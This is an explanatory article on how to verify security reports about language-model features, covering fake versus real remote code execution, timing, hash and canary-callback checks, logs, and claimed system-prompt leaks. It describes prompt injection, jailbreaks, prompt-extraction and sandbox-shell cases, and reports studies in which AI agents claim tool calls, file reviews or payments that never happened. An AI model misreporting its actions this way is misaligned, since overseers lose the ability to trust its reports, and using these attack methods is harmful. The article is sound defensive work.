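# Evidence standards for reporting vulnerabilities in language-model features

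## What is being tested, and why the model's word is not evidence

A language-model feature is a part of a software product that depends on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Examples include customer-service chatbots, email assistants and coding agents. Companies hire security testers to attack these features before criminals do, which is usually called penetration testing or red teaming. Outsiders attack them too, sometimes for a reward. In both cases, the tester writes a report that someone else has to decide whether to believe.

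With ordinary software, the evidence is usually something the software did, such as displaying another customer's invoice when the tester changed a number in a web address. With a language-model feature, the most readily available evidence is a conversation, and the model can produce the words "I have deleted the file" whether or not a file was deleted. Model narration here means text that describes a model's actions, inputs or knowledge, with no independent record that the description is true. Some reported vulnerabilities consist only of narration, but the people who receive reports also reject some real leaks because they look just like narration.

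### One request, followed through

Imagine an online shop with an assistant on its website. A signed-in customer types, "Where is order 4417, and if it is late, can I have the delivery fee back?"

The user interface, here a chat box in the browser, passes the sentence to the application server, ordinary software that the shop's programmers wrote. The server records who has signed in and assembles one long text for the model. The text begins with the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model (be polite, never discuss another customer's orders). It then includes the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, such as the shop's refund policy, and a list of tools. A tool is a function in the shop's software that the model can request. This shop has one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds.

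The model itself cannot look up an order. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a structured request containing the name of the lookup tool and the number 4417. The server runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. (For a few tools, such as web search, the model's provider can run the operation on its own machines, so the record starts there.) OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the exchange in five steps, the last of which is either a final answer or another tool call. In the shop, the lookup shows that the order is four days late, so the model outputs a second request, this time for the refund tool. The server runs it, and the payment system moves the money. The model tells the customer that the order is late and the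 fee is on its way back only after these steps. If the programmers set up logging, the logs now hold an entry for each tool call, and the payment system has its own record.

Take the refund call out of this story and leave the last sentence in. The customer's screen looks exactly the same.

| Part | What it does | Can it change or disclose anything? |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Takes in typing, displays replies | Yes: it shows text to whoever has signed in, and may load links or images in a reply |
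| Application server | Assembles the text, checks who is asking, runs tools | Yes: it holds the permissions |
| System prompt | Instructs the model | No, though its own text can leak |
| Model | Generates text, including requests for tools | Only through the other parts |
| Retrieved documents | Supply facts, and sometimes an attacker's instructions | No, though their text can leak |
| Tools | Look up, write, send, pay | Yes |
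| Logs | Record what the other parts did | No, unless the wrong person can read them |

The model's row needs a qualification because a reply, though only text, can be a disclosure if the server gave the model private information and the interface shows the reply to the wrong person. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's own testing, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise assuming that a model that receives untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and that a model that receives private information will output it.

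### Why a description can appear without the event

A language model produces text one fragment at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next fragment is, given all the text so far, and one of the likely ones is added to the end. After a customer asks for a refund, "I have refunded the fee" is a likely continuation, and the model can produce it without any check of the payment system. If the refund did go through, the tool's result is part of the text and makes the sentence more likely, so a model's statements about its own actions are often true. But the model can write the same sentence when there is no such result.

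A plausible false statement of this kind is usually called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews another source, the tuning of models on human ratings, which tend to favor answers that agree with the rater.

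Testers can make the problem much worse by how they ask. A request to act as a computer terminal is a request for fiction, so a model that invents command output has followed the instruction correctly. A leading question ("you can see the admin panel now, so what is in it?") puts a false premise in the text the model continues, and tuning towards agreement makes the model more likely to accept it. If a tester asks for the contents of a file called payroll_2026 and gets a table of salaries under that title, the tester has learned nothing from the match, because the title was in the question.

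Models also report events that did not happen when nobody has set such a trap. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored 33,583 recorded runs of thirteen agents (models that work through a task by calling tools) on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported tool results without having executed any call. The main cause was that the program around the model let it write an action and a final answer in one output, then accepted the answer and never ran the action. The models are now old and the rates are specific to that program, but the mechanism still matters because the transcript of such a run contains a line that looks like a tool call even though no tool ran.

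Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which the tool always runs but never returns anything usable. They asked for exact values held in fictional internal systems, such as the balance of a numbered account, and counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's output could not support or declined for a made-up reason. Under a prompt like one a real product might use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses 14.1% of the time. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed. It was zero when the tool returned an explicit error and 45.3% when the tool reported success but had blanked out the value as redacted. Some of those responses only repeated the blanked-out field as the answer, but an invented value would look to a tester exactly like a successful bypass of the redaction.

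More recent models also misreport what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, sets of files to review and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as touching it. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. More capable models within a family were no better at disclosing it. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding and warn against applying these rates to other work. Overstating how much one has read is less serious than inventing a server breach, but in both cases the report does not match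 the record, and people use these products every day.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) provides useful terms for such cases. False success is an unsupported claim that an action worked, such as "I verified the page" after the browser timed out. Fabricated detail is specific content that would need evidence the model never received, such as a description of a missing attachment.

A model's denials deserve no more trust than its claims. Sethi's team also found refusals that cited a restriction that did not exist. The model declined to give an account balance, saying it had no access to balances, when its only tool was built to fetch them. Such refusals were rare, under 2% of responses in the conditions the team tabulated for this measure, but a tester who rules out a capability because the chatbot denied having it is still relying on the model's word.

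### What counts as a finding

A finding is one reported weakness, meaning a flaw that makes an attack possible, together with its evidence and a severity rating. A proof of concept is a repeatable demonstration that someone can exploit the weakness. Triage is the recipient's first check of whether a report is valid and how urgent it is. A false positive is a finding whose reported weakness turns out not to exist. Many reports arrive through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports. OpenAI runs a bug bounty for its own services.

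A security boundary is a limit that the system is meant to enforce. Microsoft's criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix describe it as a separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. For example, the user boundary in Windows is meant to stop one user from reading or tampering with another's data without authorization. The criteria also list things that people mistake for boundaries. An administrator who reaches the innermost layer of Windows has not crossed a security boundary, because administrators already control the machine.

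In the shop, the server's check on who is asking protects each customer's orders. The line in the system prompt about other customers' orders is an instruction, which a model may not follow. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises operators in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to enforce access checks outside the model.

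Impact is what an attacker gains or a victim loses once a boundary is crossed, and without it there is usually nothing to report. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They advise against counting behaviour that has no security impact. OpenAI's bounty rules apply the same idea to chatbots. Getting the model to pretend to run code or reveal secrets counts as hallucination and is out of scope. Model output earns a reward only if it has a further, directly verifiable effect on a service's security.

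Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft separate a vulnerability's weakness from its impact, since the two are easily confused. They describe each case under five headings: the System under test; the Actor whom the testers imitate; the Tactics, Techniques and Procedures of the attack; the Weakness; and the Impact. Their example is an assistant that summarizes a user's email. A scammer (the Actor) sends a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to output a malicious link. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows text planted in a document or email as if it were an instruction. The Weakness is that models struggle to tell instructions from data. The Impact depends on the link and whether the victim clicks it, and could be stolen data or malware on the victim's computer.

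The separation matters because the same weakness can have very different impacts. In an assistant that can only write poems, the same flaw would let the scammer change only the poem. The weakness can also lie outside the model. In another of Microsoft's cases, an outdated video-processing component let a crafted file reach internal resources and gain higher privileges, which no conversation with a model could have confirmed or ruled out.

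### Three questions, two ways to be wrong

The scheme describes an attack but has no heading for evidence that the impact occurred. A test of a language-model feature has to establish this separately by answering three questions.

Evidence that the event happened has to come from a part of the system that would have been involved, such as the payment record in the shop's case.

An event can be real but harmless if it doesn't cross a security boundary. For example, OpenAI's assistant runs Python code for users inside a sealed-off environment, and the bounty rules exclude this because it is an intended feature.

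*Does it happen reliably?* A language model usually selects among likely continuations partly at random, so an attack can work once and fail on the next attempt. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers who find a prompt that elicits a harmful response may still not know how likely it is to work again.

If a tester reports an invented vulnerability, engineers search for a flaw that does not exist and take the next report less seriously. If a tester or triage team dismisses a real one, anyone else who finds it can still exploit it. The second mistake is harder to notice because nobody goes on looking, and "the model made it up" is a convenient reason to close a report. That explanation is a factual claim about the system and needs checking like any other. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives a rough idea of triage outcomes. Of more than 140 reports on Google's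 generative AI products, about one in six led to a mitigation, similar to the rate across its wider bounty programme. The figure does not show how many of the rest were invented, or whether any were real flaws that triage missed.

Sims, in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, separates a lead, which is worth investigating, from a validated finding, which someone has tested and proven, and argues that validation guards against underreporting as much as overreporting. A striking chat transcript is a lead, and it may mix true and false claims. In one travel-booking run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the agent announced a payment and a confirmed reservation that appeared nowhere in its tool output, then created real calendar events from the invented details. A tester who believed the whole transcript would have reported a booking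 that the record did not support, and one who discarded it because of the invention would have missed the calendar changes.

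## Checking claims that a command or tool ran

An outside tester claims to have executed commands on a company's server through the AI assistant on its website. The tester attaches a screenshot in which the assistant answers the Linux command `id` with a plausible user name and account number. If the claim is true, this is remote code execution (RCE), one of the most serious vulnerabilities, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Abraham Kang, a security researcher at Grammarly, works through such a report in Cyber Defense Magazine's *Fake (Hallucinated) Remote Code Execution (RCEs) in LLM Applications*.

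Kang sent the assistant the same request and got an answer with warnings and explanations, which the tester's screenshot lacked. Two earlier messages were enough to remove them. In those messages, the user conceded that the assistant could not execute commands and told it to show only what the output would ideally look like, without warnings or apologies. The assistant then imitated a terminal without comment. A screenshot of the last exchange leaves such messages out, so anyone who checks such a report needs the whole conversation and should also try the alleged attack in a new one.

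Timing showed that the assistant had only imitated running commands. Kang asked it to run a command that makes a computer wait 20 seconds, and it replied in 5 to 6 seconds, its usual time. The tester may have been dishonest, since a good finding of this kind can earn $10,000 or more, or may not have known that models imitate running commands.

People also mistake a chatbot's claim that it is using a tool for evidence that the tool ran. A guide to attacking support chatbots on pingback.sh has a sample conversation in which the chatbot answers "Let me look that up for you" and then gives an account's subscription plan and last login. The guide treats this as confirmation that a tool ran. But *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, described its intention to use a tool but made no valid call in any of 2,250 tasks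 when asked to reason first about whether it needed one. A quick check is to ask the chatbot about a newly invented email address. If it gives account details for that address too, it is making them up.

### How an application comes to run a model's code

Some products deliberately execute code that the model writes. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe the usual design in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. A user asks a question in plain words, such as how much customers spent on household products in March. The application inserts the question into a prepared prompt and asks the model for a short program. The model returns the program as text, and the application passes it to a function such as Python's `exec`, which runs whatever code it receives. The user then sees the result.

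This is a sensible way to get a correct total, but a user may be able to word the question so that the model writes a command to list the server's files, and the application will run that too. The weakness is in the application, which runs untrusted code without enough restriction.

To look for this flaw, the researchers built LLMSmith, which traces backwards through a framework's source code from functions that run code to functions that accept a user's question. In 11 frameworks (ready-made components, such as LangChain, for building these applications), it found 51 such paths, 44 of which could run arbitrary code. On some of the others, an attacker could not control what reached the dangerous function, or the framework ran the code inside an isolated container. Kang recommends reading the code behind a reported RCE for calls to functions like `exec`. The LLMSmith results support that advice,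 but someone still has to show that the attacker's text reaches the call.

The team then tested 51 public applications in stages (the number of paths is also 51, by coincidence). Each application first had to show that it worked, for example by doing a simple sum. The testers then gave it a "hallucination test" of three questions that are hard to answer without running code, and tried system commands only after that.

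| Stage | What counts as success | Applications, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination test | At least two of three hard calculations are right | 20 |
| Command execution | A system command runs | 16 |
| Network access | A request arrives at the researchers' server | 16 |
| Reverse shell | The application's server connects out to the researchers and accepts their commands | 14 |
| Root | The researchers gain full administrator rights | 4 |

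A seventeenth application let the researchers send their own commands to its database but not run arbitrary code. Of the 34 applications they could not exploit, 13 were broken and 10 had no ability to run code. A tester who relied on the chat alone could easily have reported some of those ten as vulnerable. In one application, the researchers asked for lines 5 to 10 of a file called test.py and got odd-looking output. The developer and a review of the code confirmed that the application could not execute anything and that the model had invented the lines.

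These applications date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are long out of date, but prompt injection can still lead to code execution. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates this in coding agents running on models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### Making the server wait

Security testers have long used delays like Kang's 20-second one on ordinary websites when a command would produce no visible output, and the technique's weaknesses are well known. ZAP, a free program that scans websites for vulnerabilities, has many rules that rely on delays. According to ZAP's *Active Scan Rules*, a delay suggests a real flaw if the unmodified request is not slow and the tester can control how long the modified one takes. ZAP's developers also advise running few tests at once, because a busy server is slow even without an attack.

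False alarms are common enough that users report them. In *Remote OS Command Injection* (2021), a discussion on ZAP's mailing list, a user had received an alert, and Simon Bennetts of the ZAP project suggested trying a longer delay. The user had already done so, and the response time had not changed. Bennetts thought the alert sounded like a false positive. In *ZAP returned false positive once, didn't show up again*, Chris (2023) described a database vulnerability that did not appear in a second scan, and a ZAP developer suspected a timing test was responsible. ZAP's *Timing Related Scan Rule Changes* (2025) records that the project separated more of its timing rules from the others and labelled them.

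Language models make the problem worse because their response time varies with the length of the answer and the load on the provider, so one slow reply is weak evidence that a command ran. A better test starts with a control run, in which the tester sends the request several times without a delay and notes the usual range of response times. The tester then flips a coin before each of ten further requests, asking for a 20-second wait on heads and no wait on tails.

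If no command runs, the coin should have no effect on the response time. The chance that ten coin flips exactly match whatever pattern of slow and fast replies the server produces is then (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If the command runs, the replies on heads should take about 20 seconds longer than the others every time. Varying the length of the wait makes the test stricter, because an accidental delay would also have to match the requested number of seconds.

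This argument has a gap because the model can read the request and might imitate a long wait by writing a long answer, for instance by counting the seconds. The tester should compare the lengths of the replies or require a one-word reply.

A fast reply also doesn't prove that a command didn't run. The application may stop any command after a few seconds, or it may start the command in the background and reply at once. In Kang's case, the warnings supported the same conclusion as the timing. Without them, the 5 to 6 second response time would have shown only that the reply didn't wait for a 20-second command to finish.

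A dishonest reporter can also easily fake the delay in a video by slowing down their own network connection by 20 seconds. Kang therefore tells companies to run the command themselves instead of asking the reporter for a demonstration.

### Asking for an answer that needs a computer

A tester can check whether a feature really runs code by asking it to run code that hashes a random string, then comparing the result with a hash computed on their own machine. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters, and changing one letter of the input changes the output completely. A model that only imitates a terminal will produce a plausible 64-character string that doesn't match the tester's hash.

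The string has to be new because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a model may have memorized the hash of a common word such as "hello". Models can also memorize less obvious answers. In *The Token Games* (2026), a contest in which models set each other programming puzzles, GPT-5.5 set a puzzle whose solver would apparently have to search through about 4.3 billion numbers, hashing each one. Claude Opus 4.7 answered correctly without searching. The puzzle was a disguised version of Bitcoin's first block, and the winning number has been public since 2009. For the same reason, nobody should reuse a test string from a publication. Liu and Li's slides for a talk on LLMSmith, *LLM4Shell*, contain the same example string as the LLMSmith paper.

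LLMSmith's hallucination test asked an application to compute a hash, decode text in an encoding called base85, and do a calculation with large numbers. Two correct answers were enough, so an application could pass without getting the hash right. That was reasonable for a first filter in 2023, but models have since become much better at arithmetic. Sun and colleagues tested fairly small open models without tools, and even these solved 54.4% of medium tasks, which include multiplying three-digit numbers, and 15.5% of hard ones.

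One of ZAP's rules tests for code execution by asking the server to print the product of two random integers. This works on an ordinary website because a page that merely repeats the attacker's input will contain the two integers but not their product. A language model may multiply the integers without running any code, so a correct product from a model doesn't prove that code ran.

A correct SHA-256 hash is very strong evidence that a command ran, but not a logical proof, because a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers could in principle compute the hash itself. The steps are simple enough to do by hand. Vice's *This Is What Mining Bitcoin by Hand Looks Like* describes how the engineer Ken Shirriff did the Bitcoin version, which applies SHA-256 twice, with pencil and paper at a rate of 0.67 hashes a day.

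The tester can remove most of the remaining doubt by asking for a chain of hashes, each computed from the one before. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without tools or written reasoning, includes a benchmark of this type that uses small hash functions invented for the purpose. An error at any step gives a completely different final answer. With SHA-256, an ordinary computer can finish a chain of 100,000 hashes in less than a second, whereas a model working in text would have to carry out over a hundred million small operations without an error. A chain also fixes the weakness in the timing test. If the code waits only when the last digit of the final hash is odd, a model that has not run the code lacks the information it needs to fake the delay correctly.

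A correct hash shows only that some computer ran code, and that computer may not belong to the client. Two of the applications that Liu and colleagues tested ran the model's code in the user's own web browser, so the attacker was running commands on their own laptop. The model's provider may also have run the code on its machines, or the feature may have a tool that only computes hashes.

To find out which machine was involved, the client can put a random value in a file on the server and keep it from the tester, who then asks for the hash of that file. Only something that has read the file can answer. (A wrong answer does not rule out execution, by the way. The model may have miscopied a correct result, or the application may have rejected the code before it ran.)

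### Having the server call back

Evidence from delays and hashes still arrives through the chat. In an out-of-band callback, the tested system instead sends a network request to a server that the tester controls, and the server records it. The requested address contains a canary, a unique random value whose appearance elsewhere shows that a particular event took place.

Escape's *Injection*, part of the documentation for a commercial security scanner, describes an automated version of this check. The scanner prompts the model to run a command that contacts Escape's collecting server, using a different identifier in the address for each attempt. It reports a vulnerability if the server receives a request with that identifier, or if the chatbot's reply contains a phrase that the server sends back to visitors. The server's record is better evidence because a model could have learned the phrase,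 which is fixed and publicly documented. Escape also saves the full prompt and the raw requests so that the customer can check them.

The identifier, or canary, distinguishes the test's request from the unsolicited requests that servers on the public internet receive all day. If the canary is 128 random bits, a guess has a 1/2 chance of matching each bit and a (1/2)^128 chance, about 3 in 10^39, of matching them all. With n different guesses, the probability is n × 2^-128, so a machine that made a billion guesses per second for a hundred years would still have only about a 1 in 10^20 chance of finding the canary. If the canary reaches the collecting server, it almost certainly did not get there through a lucky guess.

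The calculation assumes that the guesser has never seen the canary, but many programs may have had access to it. If the tester types an address into a chat, the chat program may fetch the page to show a link preview. Email filters open links to look for malware. A colleague may paste the report into another chat program, which then makes its own preview. Many assistants also have a tool for opening web pages, which would set off both of Escape's signals in normal use. In all these cases the callback is real, but no attacker's command has run.

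Testers can rule out requests made by link previews in two ways, and should probably use both. They can do a control run, in which they send an address with a different canary in an ordinary sentence, without any command, and see whether a request arrives. They can also leave the final canary out of the prompt and include only a random string, which the command has to hash many times before putting the result in the address. A link preview can fetch only the address written in the message, so it will request the wrong one. The second method also settles the case in which the canary appears in the chatbot's reply, because the model could have copied a canary from the prompt without running the command.

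The collecting server also records where a request came from, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove that the client's system sent it. Kang warns against accepting a ping as proof. A ping is a small message that tests whether a machine is reachable, and its sender can give a false return address. Faking the source of a web request is much harder because the two machines must exchange messages before the request goes through. However, a reporter can rent a machine from the client's cloud provider and send a genuine request from a similar address. The client's staff should therefore choose the canary, use their own collecting server and send the prompt themselves.

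A command may have run even if no callback arrives, because many companies block outgoing connections from the machines that run a model's code. Liu and colleagues therefore made network access a separate stage after command execution and used it to judge how much damage an attacker could do.

### Looking at the logs

Someone with access to the system can check its logs to see what ran. The most useful log entry comes from the component that executed the command, and records the time, the user's session, the exact command and whether it succeeded. For a tool call, it records the tool's name, the inputs and the result.

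A canary in the logs shows that a command ran only if it appears in the record of executed commands. Most applications also store the conversation, which contains the canary, so a general log search will usually find it whether or not anything ran. A recorded tool request is not enough either, since the server may have refused it or, as with Gurram's agents, never acted on it.

Business tools often leave a second record outside the AI feature. To test whether the online shop's assistant really issues refunds, the client can create a test order for an unusual amount, such as 31.47, and look for a refund of that amount in the payment system. The amount is a weak canary because it could match another order by coincidence in a busy shop, so the order number and time should match as well.

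An empty log is weak evidence that no command ran if nobody has checked that the logging works. The programmers may have recorded only errors, or the tool may have run on the model provider's machines. Before relying on a missing entry, the client should run a harmless command by the normal route and confirm that it appears in the log. An attacker with full control of a machine can also edit its logs, so it helps to keep a copy elsewhere.

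Outside testers rarely see any of this, but they can make the client's search much easier by giving the exact time of each attempt, the account they used and the canary.

### When running code is the product

A tester can prove that a command ran without having found a vulnerability. In *Prompt Injecting Your Way to Shell*, Figueroa (2024) explored the environment where ChatGPT runs code, and was able to list directories, upload and move files, and execute scripts. The commands did run, but in the sandbox, the isolated environment that OpenAI provides for this purpose.

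To claim a reward from OpenAI for code execution outside the sandbox, a tester must include the output of `uname -a`, a command that prints the machine's name and operating system details. The rules show what this command prints inside the sandbox, including a system version from January 2016 that helps identify it. The command `whoami`, which prints the current user's name, returns "sandbox" there. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, found these lines more useful than OpenAI's official documentation of the code execution feature.

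The rule works well for rejecting claims. If the output matches the published example, the code ran inside the sandbox or the model repeated a public text, and neither is an escape. A different output proves much less, because a model that can imitate the output of `id` can also imitate the output of `uname -a`. Someone who has escaped the sandbox should be able to produce better evidence, such as the hash of a file that OpenAI placed outside it, or a command that OpenAI can find in another machine's logs.

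### A database and a shell

Two published cases show how much the source of the evidence matters. In Synack's *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot*, Kuldeep Pandya, a tester in the security company's network, describes a login page that accepted any user name. Logging in gave access to a chatbot that, according to its own replies, could run database queries on employee data. Pandya asked how many departments there were, and the chatbot answered 73. It then listed ten departments, gave the current database user as "postgres", named the tables and returned ten rows from the "person" table. After reporting the issue, Pandya got it to list files on the server.

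All the information about the database in this account came from the chatbot. The user name is particularly weak evidence because "postgres" is the standard administrator name in PostgreSQL, a very common database program, and a model could easily guess it. Pandya writes that the chatbot ran a query to find the number of departments, but shows no record from the database itself.

The login flaw was in the website and did not involve the model. The site gave Pandya a valid authentication cookie, the small file by which a site recognizes a signed-in user, for any random name. Synack's own team also accepted the report quickly and paid for it. The database access was therefore probably real, since the team could check it, but Pandya does not say what the team checked.

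A better check would have taken a few minutes. PostgreSQL can compute hashes and wait for a given number of seconds, so Pandya could have asked for the hash of a new string and then for a few delays of random length. The client could have looked for those queries in the database's log, or compared one of the ten rows with the real table.

Praetorian, another security company, produced stronger evidence in a test of a desktop assistant built on Claude Opus 4.5. Its testers got the assistant to run their program, which connected to a listening program they controlled and opened a shell, letting them type commands directly to the operating system. They entered `id`, which returned an account named "appuser" with user ID 1001.

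On the screen this looks much like the `id` output in the report that Kang examined, but in Kang's case a language model received the command and wrote the answer. Praetorian's command and its answer travelled over a network connection that didn't involve the model, and the client could look for that connection in its own network records.

The shell was still inside a sandbox, and "appuser" is an ordinary account without special rights. But the testers found that the sandbox contained the application's system prompts, its tool definitions and the server code that ran its connections to other services. If the sandbox had been empty, the client might fairly have called the shell access an intended feature, as OpenAI does. Praetorian reports that the testers took no customer data and that the client has since fixed the flaw.

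## Checking claims that a prompt or private data leaked

A claim that a command ran concerns something outside the chat, but leaked text can do harm just by appearing on the screen, as when the shop's assistant shows one customer another customer's address. To check a claimed leak, the tester has to find out where the text came from.

### Where secret-looking text comes from

Suppose the assistant prints some internal rules, a password and a stranger's address. The shop's software may have given the model this text or delivered a reply meant for someone else, and either would be a real leak. The model may also have invented the text or memorized it, since models can reproduce some passages from their training data. Or the tester may have supplied it earlier, in an uploaded file or in the question itself.

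Testers can easily misjudge memorized text because it may be genuine but come from a different source than they think. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, he first noticed it when the model seemed to be hallucinating fragments of such a document. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the document was real but was not in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. A report of a leaked system prompt would therefore have named the wrong source, but a triage team would also have been mistaken to dismiss the text as invented.

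*Training Data Vomit* (2026), a tester's account of an experiment on Google's Gemini, claims a leak on weak evidence. When asked for an enormous amount of repetitive output, the model produced working website code and a personal journal entry. The tester concluded that this had to be memorized data from real people because models do not invent such things, but models write working code and convincing diaries on request. Google closed the report as intended behaviour. When the problem later disappeared, the tester took this as an admission, although a company has good reason to stop its model from printing pages of unrelated text even if all of it is invented. Finding the original journal entry would have been much better evidence.

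A web search for unusual phrases from the passage can find a published original. A client can also send the same request to the same model on a separate installation that has a different system prompt and no customer data. If the passage appears there too, it did not come from the client's live data. If it doesn't appear, the test shows little, because the model may recite the passage only occasionally.

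Information that came from the tester is harder to spot in a long conversation. *When an AI Cannot Tell a Leak from a Hallucination* describes a test of AI Fiesta, a product that shows answers from several models side by side. The tester made up sensitive-sounding file names and asked for the files. One model, after a warning that its answer would be hypothetical, produced a file path, credentials and the status code of a successful request. Another reply contained accurate details of the tester's career, which the product had stored as account memory. These details made the invented credentials look more believable, but they were the tester's own, so they did not show that anyone else's data had leaked.

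The tester then asked which items were real. One model's reply listed several as real and named the files they came from, while another's labeled the same kinds of values synthetic. A later reply retracted the earlier account and stated that the files did not exist. A model can invent a source as easily as a password, so asking it where something came from only produces more unverified text.

### Comparing a supposed system prompt with the real one

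The operator has the true system prompt, so the simplest check is to put the two texts next to each other. (Whether the leak matters is a separate question.) Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, set out two ways to score the match. The strict one requires every sentence of the real prompt to appear word for word in the recovered text. The looser one finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing other words in between, and calculates

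share recovered = length of the common sequence / length of the real prompt.

A share of 90% or more counts as a match. (The calculation actually uses tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process.)

The looser score isn't affected by changes in spacing and capital letters, but it also doesn't count anything the model added. If a real prompt has 200 words and the recovered text contains 185 of them in order, the score is 92.5%, even if the model also made up 300 words of secret policies. A client can catch this by also dividing the 185 matching words by the length of the recovered text. The result is 185/485, or 38%, so most of what the tester reported is not in the prompt.

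The client should compare the recovered text with the version of the prompt that the model received in that conversation, because operators revise their prompts and often insert the date, the user's name or a list of tools. The client should also score the recovered text against a few unrelated prompts. Many system prompts tell the model to be helpful and to refuse illegal requests, so a match on sentences like these is very weak evidence of a leak.

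DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, disputed a reported leak on March 27, 2025. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle vulnerability reports, had notified it of two jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In a statement included in the center's note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), DeepSeek accepted that the example was a jailbreak but said that the supposed system prompt and "internal parameters" in it were hallucinations and that no information had leaked.

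DeepSeek could read its own prompt, so it was in a much better position to know than the reporter. But it also had an interest in the answer, and the published statement refers only to "internal discussions" and includes no comparison of the two texts. The note includes the statement but no judgment on whether it is correct. A company that doesn't want to publish its prompt could let a coordinator compare the texts in confidence and publish only the result.

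### When repeated answers agree

Outside testers rarely have the real prompt to compare against, so they usually ask the model for it many times and check whether the answers agree. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because within one conversation the model can copy its earlier answer. The wording of the request should also vary, and it should not suggest the prompt's content.

Zhang and colleagues built an early version of this test. They sent up to 105 differently worded requests for each prompt, then trained a second model to predict whether an extraction was genuine based on how closely the answers agreed. Its high-confidence predictions were correct more than 90% of the time for every model they plotted except Alpaca-7B, for which they were correct about 80% of the time.

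Those results came from a favourable setting, in which every service had a real prompt to leak and the best guess recovered at least 90% of it in 68% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. A larger share of real bug reports may be invented, in which case more of the detector's high-confidence results would be wrong.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between answers to judge whether extraction had succeeded on 41 commercial models. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. They calculated one score for repeated attempts with the same technique and another for attempts with different techniques. They counted an extraction as successful if the two scores averaged at least 0.7, and all 41 models met this threshold.

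The researchers checked some extractions against outside evidence. Their text for Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt published by its developer, xAI. For one part of Anthropic's Claude Code, their text had a similarity of 0.94 to a prompt others had recovered from the program's files. In experiments where they knew the true prompt, agreement across attempts and accuracy rose together. But they acknowledge that for models without a public prompt, the score measures "agreement across attempts rather than accuracy".

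The researchers' own data show that consistent answers can be false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one, however the researchers asked. This is probably because the models had learned from text written by other companies' models. Invented system prompts can match for a similar reason, since a model trained on many system prompts may produce a typical one every time someone asks for its own. The researchers classified 68% of the extractions as containing only a basic identity and generic guidelines.

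Some of the models may also have had no hidden prompt to extract, because the researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models and lets them write the system prompt. A model asked for its hidden prompt can describe one even if none exists.

Agreement between answers can be quite strong evidence of a real leak when they share a detail nobody could predict, but agreement on something like "be helpful and honest" is close to worthless. Suppose, for illustration, that real prompts produce consistent answers 95% of the time and invented ones 80% of the time. A tester who starts with even odds that the leak is real and then sees consistent answers should move to odds of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 54%. If the answers all contain the same odd detail, such as an internal product name, and invented prompts would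 agree on such a detail only 1% of the time, the odds become 0.95/0.01, or 95 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3 by asking for the prompt in French, translating the answer back into English and comparing it with a version that Anthropic's Askell had made public. The published version was from March 4, 2024, but the recovered text gave the current date as March 13. A model reciting the published prompt from memory would not have produced the later date.

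Asking the model to confirm its answer adds no evidence of a leak. Lumenova AI's *Will Frontier AIs Inadvertently Leak Their System Prompts?* (2025) reports a test in which testers had three models write a system prompt for an exact copy of themselves, then asked whether the result was an exact replica of the real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 said yes, and o4-mini refused to answer. Because the request was to write a prompt, a model could comply by inventing one. Lumenova AI concedes that some or all of the text may be hallucinated, although its summary still says that all three models leaked.

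### Putting a canary in the prompt

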